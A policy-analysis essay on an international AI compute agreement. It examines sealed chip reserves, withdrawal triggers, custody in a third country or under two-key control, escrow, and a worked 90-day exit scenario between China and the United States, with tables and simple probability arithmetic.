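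Letting any party end the agreement alone would be quick but dangerous. Suppose each party has a 2% chance a year of wrongly declaring the agreement dead. With two parties, the chance of at least one false declaration within ten years is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. With ten parties it is 87%. Requiring everyone to agree would solve this problem, but a party that was cheating could then block a true declaration indefinitely.

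The deadlines in MIRI's draft would help. An accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the Executive Council then orders an inspection, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. The total is about six days, and a well-rehearsed crew might start its first cluster in ten. But the Council orders inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft also lets a single party take military action, as a last resort, before the Council has reviewed it.

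Even a clear written procedure can fail. The Iran deal let any participant bring back UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no single country could veto their return. The United States tried to bring them back in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but most Council members held that it was no longer a participant and ignored the attempt. Britain, France and Germany used the same procedure in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions, but Iran, Russia and China rejected their return as invalid.

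The critic of Plan A also argues that AI danger gives no clear signal. Radar can detect nuclear missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can see them. Deterrence would work much less well if governments had to wait for a divided panel of experts to decide whether anyone had launched. Experts would often disagree about whether a new algorithm broke the agreement.

Sealed reserves are simpler, because a broken seal or a locked gate is a physical fact. The parties could agree in advance that three events entitle everyone to unseal:

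- a party gives written notice and the waiting period ends;
- a party keeps inspectors out past the deadline for their next visit;
- a party fails to explain within five days why more than an agreed number of racks are missing or unsealed.

The threshold could be the 44 racks suggested earlier for China's store. These rules would not detect a secret project that used running chips, so a party that suspected one would still have to persuade others or give notice. But the rules would let a government unseal its chips without declaring the whole agreement over, and reseal them if the alarm turned out to be false.

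### The fate of the running stock

Plan A's threat to destroy the running stock gives a government that wants to withdraw a strong reason to prepare in secret and leave without notice. If American leaders announced that they would withdraw in 90 days, China would have 90 days to decide when to stop sending the coded messages that keep new American chips working. Forethought expects a government that cheated in this way to be ready to attack its rival's data centres as soon as anyone noticed the breakout.

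An agreement could instead reward parties for giving notice before they leave. A party that gave notice would keep its running stock until the day it left, and its reserve afterwards. One that left without notice would lose its running stock at once, provided Plan A's off switches and exposed data centres worked as intended.

On the last day, a party that unsealed its reserve before shutting down its running stock would briefly have both. If it had been running 40 million chips and secretly saved one in 50, it would keep 800,000, as many as China has in its whole reserve. To limit the risk, the two sides could shut down their running stock a tenth at a time, with inspectors confirming each step before the next. A side that stopped cooperating would then be at most one step ahead. The coded messages would help, since a country can withhold them from some chips and leave the rest running. The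 owners would destroy the chips only after both sides had finished shutting them down.

If both countries shut everything down before unsealing anything, they would have almost no AI for at least 19 days, the time ready halls need to start their first clusters. By the 2030s, that could disrupt hospitals, banks and power grids. The parties could avoid this by letting each side open a small ready hall under inspection a month early, to run only stored models for essential services.

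### Home territory, a third country or two keys

Where an owner keeps its reserve largely determines whether it will get the chips back.

| Custody | Risk of seizure | Added delay | Can the owner count on its chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home territory | Low, though a rival could bomb the site | None | Yes, if the site survives |
| Third country | The host could take or freeze them | Weeks for shipping | Only if the host cooperates |
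| Two-key control | Low, but the rival could refuse to unlock them | None or indefinite | Only if the lock has a time limit |

A reserve on the owner's home territory provides the best insurance, because the owner controls the roads, the power supply and the guards. It also makes cheating easiest, since the owner can open the store at any time and its rivals rely on inspectors for warning. Even there, the chips would not be entirely safe. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V* notes that gathering chips at declared sites makes them easier to destroy, and counts this as an advantage because it would help other countries stop a persistent violator.

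Storing the chips in a third country would make a sudden breakout harder, but the owner would run a large risk of losing access to them. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it held in Europe. Russia had built up those reserves partly as protection against sanctions, and lost access to them when it needed them. The freeze may have been justified, but governments considering storing chips abroad will remember it. Iran did ship about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, but it received natural uranium in exchange and was not counting on getting the enriched uranium back.

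China could spread the risk by splitting its 800,000 chips evenly between two hosts. If each host had an independent 90% chance of releasing its chips, China would have an 81% chance of recovering all of them and an 18% chance of recovering half. Its chance of losing everything would be 1%, compared with 10% with a single host. It would still recover 720,000 chips on average. In a real crisis the hosts might well act together, as Western governments did with Russia's money, which would make the second host much less useful.

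Shipping the chips home would be feasible but slow. China's racks would fill 220 containers, which one modest ship could carry, while the American reserve would need 2,200. Either shipment could take several weeks, and an enemy could sink the ships. The owner could avoid shipping the chips by running them in the host country, but its models would then be there too.

Under two-key control, the owner and its rival would each hold a key, and unlocking the reserve would take both. The chips themselves would need electronic locks that nobody could bypass, because soldiers could cut off ordinary locks. Engineers have not yet shown that they can build such electronic locks. MIRI's draft mentions similar measures to discourage withdrawal, including kill switches, licences that several countries must renew, and data centres in third countries. If a rival could use such a measure on the reserve, the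 owner would have no insurance against that rival.

A time limit would solve part of this problem. Both keys together would open the store immediately, while the owner's key alone would open it after 30 days. The rival could then delay the owner but not stop it. In a cruder version that needs no new technology, the owner would keep the racks at home and the network switches in a third country. If that country refused to return the switches, the owner would have to find replacements, which might take months, but it would not lose the whole reserve. Home storage with this kind of delay seems the best compromise for most governments.

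### Escrow is a different bargain

Some of these arrangements resemble escrow, in which a country hands valuable assets to someone else and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. Escrow is one of the more speculative ideas in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals who believed this would have less reason to start a preventive war.

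A sealed reserve works as insurance only if its owner believes it will get the chips back, while escrow depends on the owner believing it could lose them. The same chips could serve both purposes if the custodian always knew who had cheated. In practice each side would accuse the other, and a custodian with the power to punish a cheater could also ruin a party that had complied.

A host that is fairly unlikely to confiscate a cheater's chips could still deter a breakout, at least with the invented numbers in the earlier example. When everyone had a reserve, a country's loss from a failed breakout was 10 if it kept its reserve and 50 if it forfeited it. If the probability of forfeiture after a failed breakout is q, the average loss is 10 + 40q. Breaking out stops being worthwhile once 30 − 0.7 × (10 + 40q) falls below 20, the value of staying in the agreement. This happens when q is above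 about 11%.

Patell and Guest identify two problems that would weaken escrow over time. A country that gains enormous power from AI may no longer care about assets it once valued. China's 800,000 chips, for example, would be a negligible fraction of Plan A's running stock by 2040. A country's intentions can also change when new leaders take over. Escrow abroad protects against this better than a seal at home, because a new government could break the seal but could not easily seize chips held in another country.

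The parties could separate the two functions. China might hold 700,000 chips at home as insurance and place 100,000 in escrow abroad, with an agreement that it could lose only the chips in escrow. It would then know in advance how much it could recover after a false accusation. The United States, with ten times as many chips, would place a million in escrow.

### A 90-day exit

In a hypothetical example, China gives 90 days' notice that it is leaving the agreement. It has 800,000 sealed H100-equivalents and the United States has 8 million, all stored on their owner's territory in data halls that are ready to run them. Each country has enough crews to follow the earlier restart schedule, and 10% of the chips no longer work. Inspectors visit every 30 days, with no cameras to monitor the chips between visits. If both countries follow the rules, they unseal their chips on day 90. If China cheats,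 it breaks its seals on day 60, just after an inspection, and the United States finds out at the next inspection on day 90.

| Day | Both unseal on day 90 | China starts 30 days early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | China gives notice | China gives notice |
| 60 | Inspectors find all seals intact | Inspectors leave and China breaks its seals |
| 79 | Both reserves still sealed | China has 100,000 chips running |
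| 90 | Running stock shuts down and both sides unseal | Running stock shuts down, and the United States finds the broken seals and unseals its own reserve |
| 95 | No reserve chips running yet | China has 720,000 running and the United States none |
| 109 | China has 100,000 running and the United States 1 million | China has 720,000 running and the United States 1 million |
| 125 | China has 720,000 running and the United States 7.2 million | China has 720,000 running and the United States 7.2 million |

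Starting early gives China 30 days as the only side running unmonitored chips. If the number of working chips rises steadily between the dates in the table, the American reserve will have done more total computing than China's by about day 118. If the United States started early instead, China would need about 230 days at full strength to match the computing the United States did before China's first cluster was ready.

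Whether a 30-day head start could decide a race to superintelligence depends on how long the race lasts. Larsen estimates that a country with ten times as many chips moves about six times as fast. If China started 30 days early and needed T days, the United States would need T/6, so China would finish first only if T were less than 30 + T/6, which means less than 36 days. With only 1.75 times as many chips, the United States would be about 1.5 times as fast, and China could win any race that took it less than about 85 days. With equal reserves and equal skill, the early starter would always finish 30 days ahead.

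A race on reserve chips alone would probably take much longer than 36 days, since Plan A estimates that a covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade. The more immediate danger is an attack. From day 90 to day 109, China would have working AI while the American reserve sat idle at sites that China's inspectors had visited every month. Chinese leaders might decide to bomb the sites before the crews could finish.

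Cameras would remove most of this advantage. If they showed the broken seals on day 61 and American leaders took five days to decide, American crews could start work on day 66. The United States would have its first million reserve chips running on day 85, six days after China's first 100,000 and five days before the agreement was due to end.
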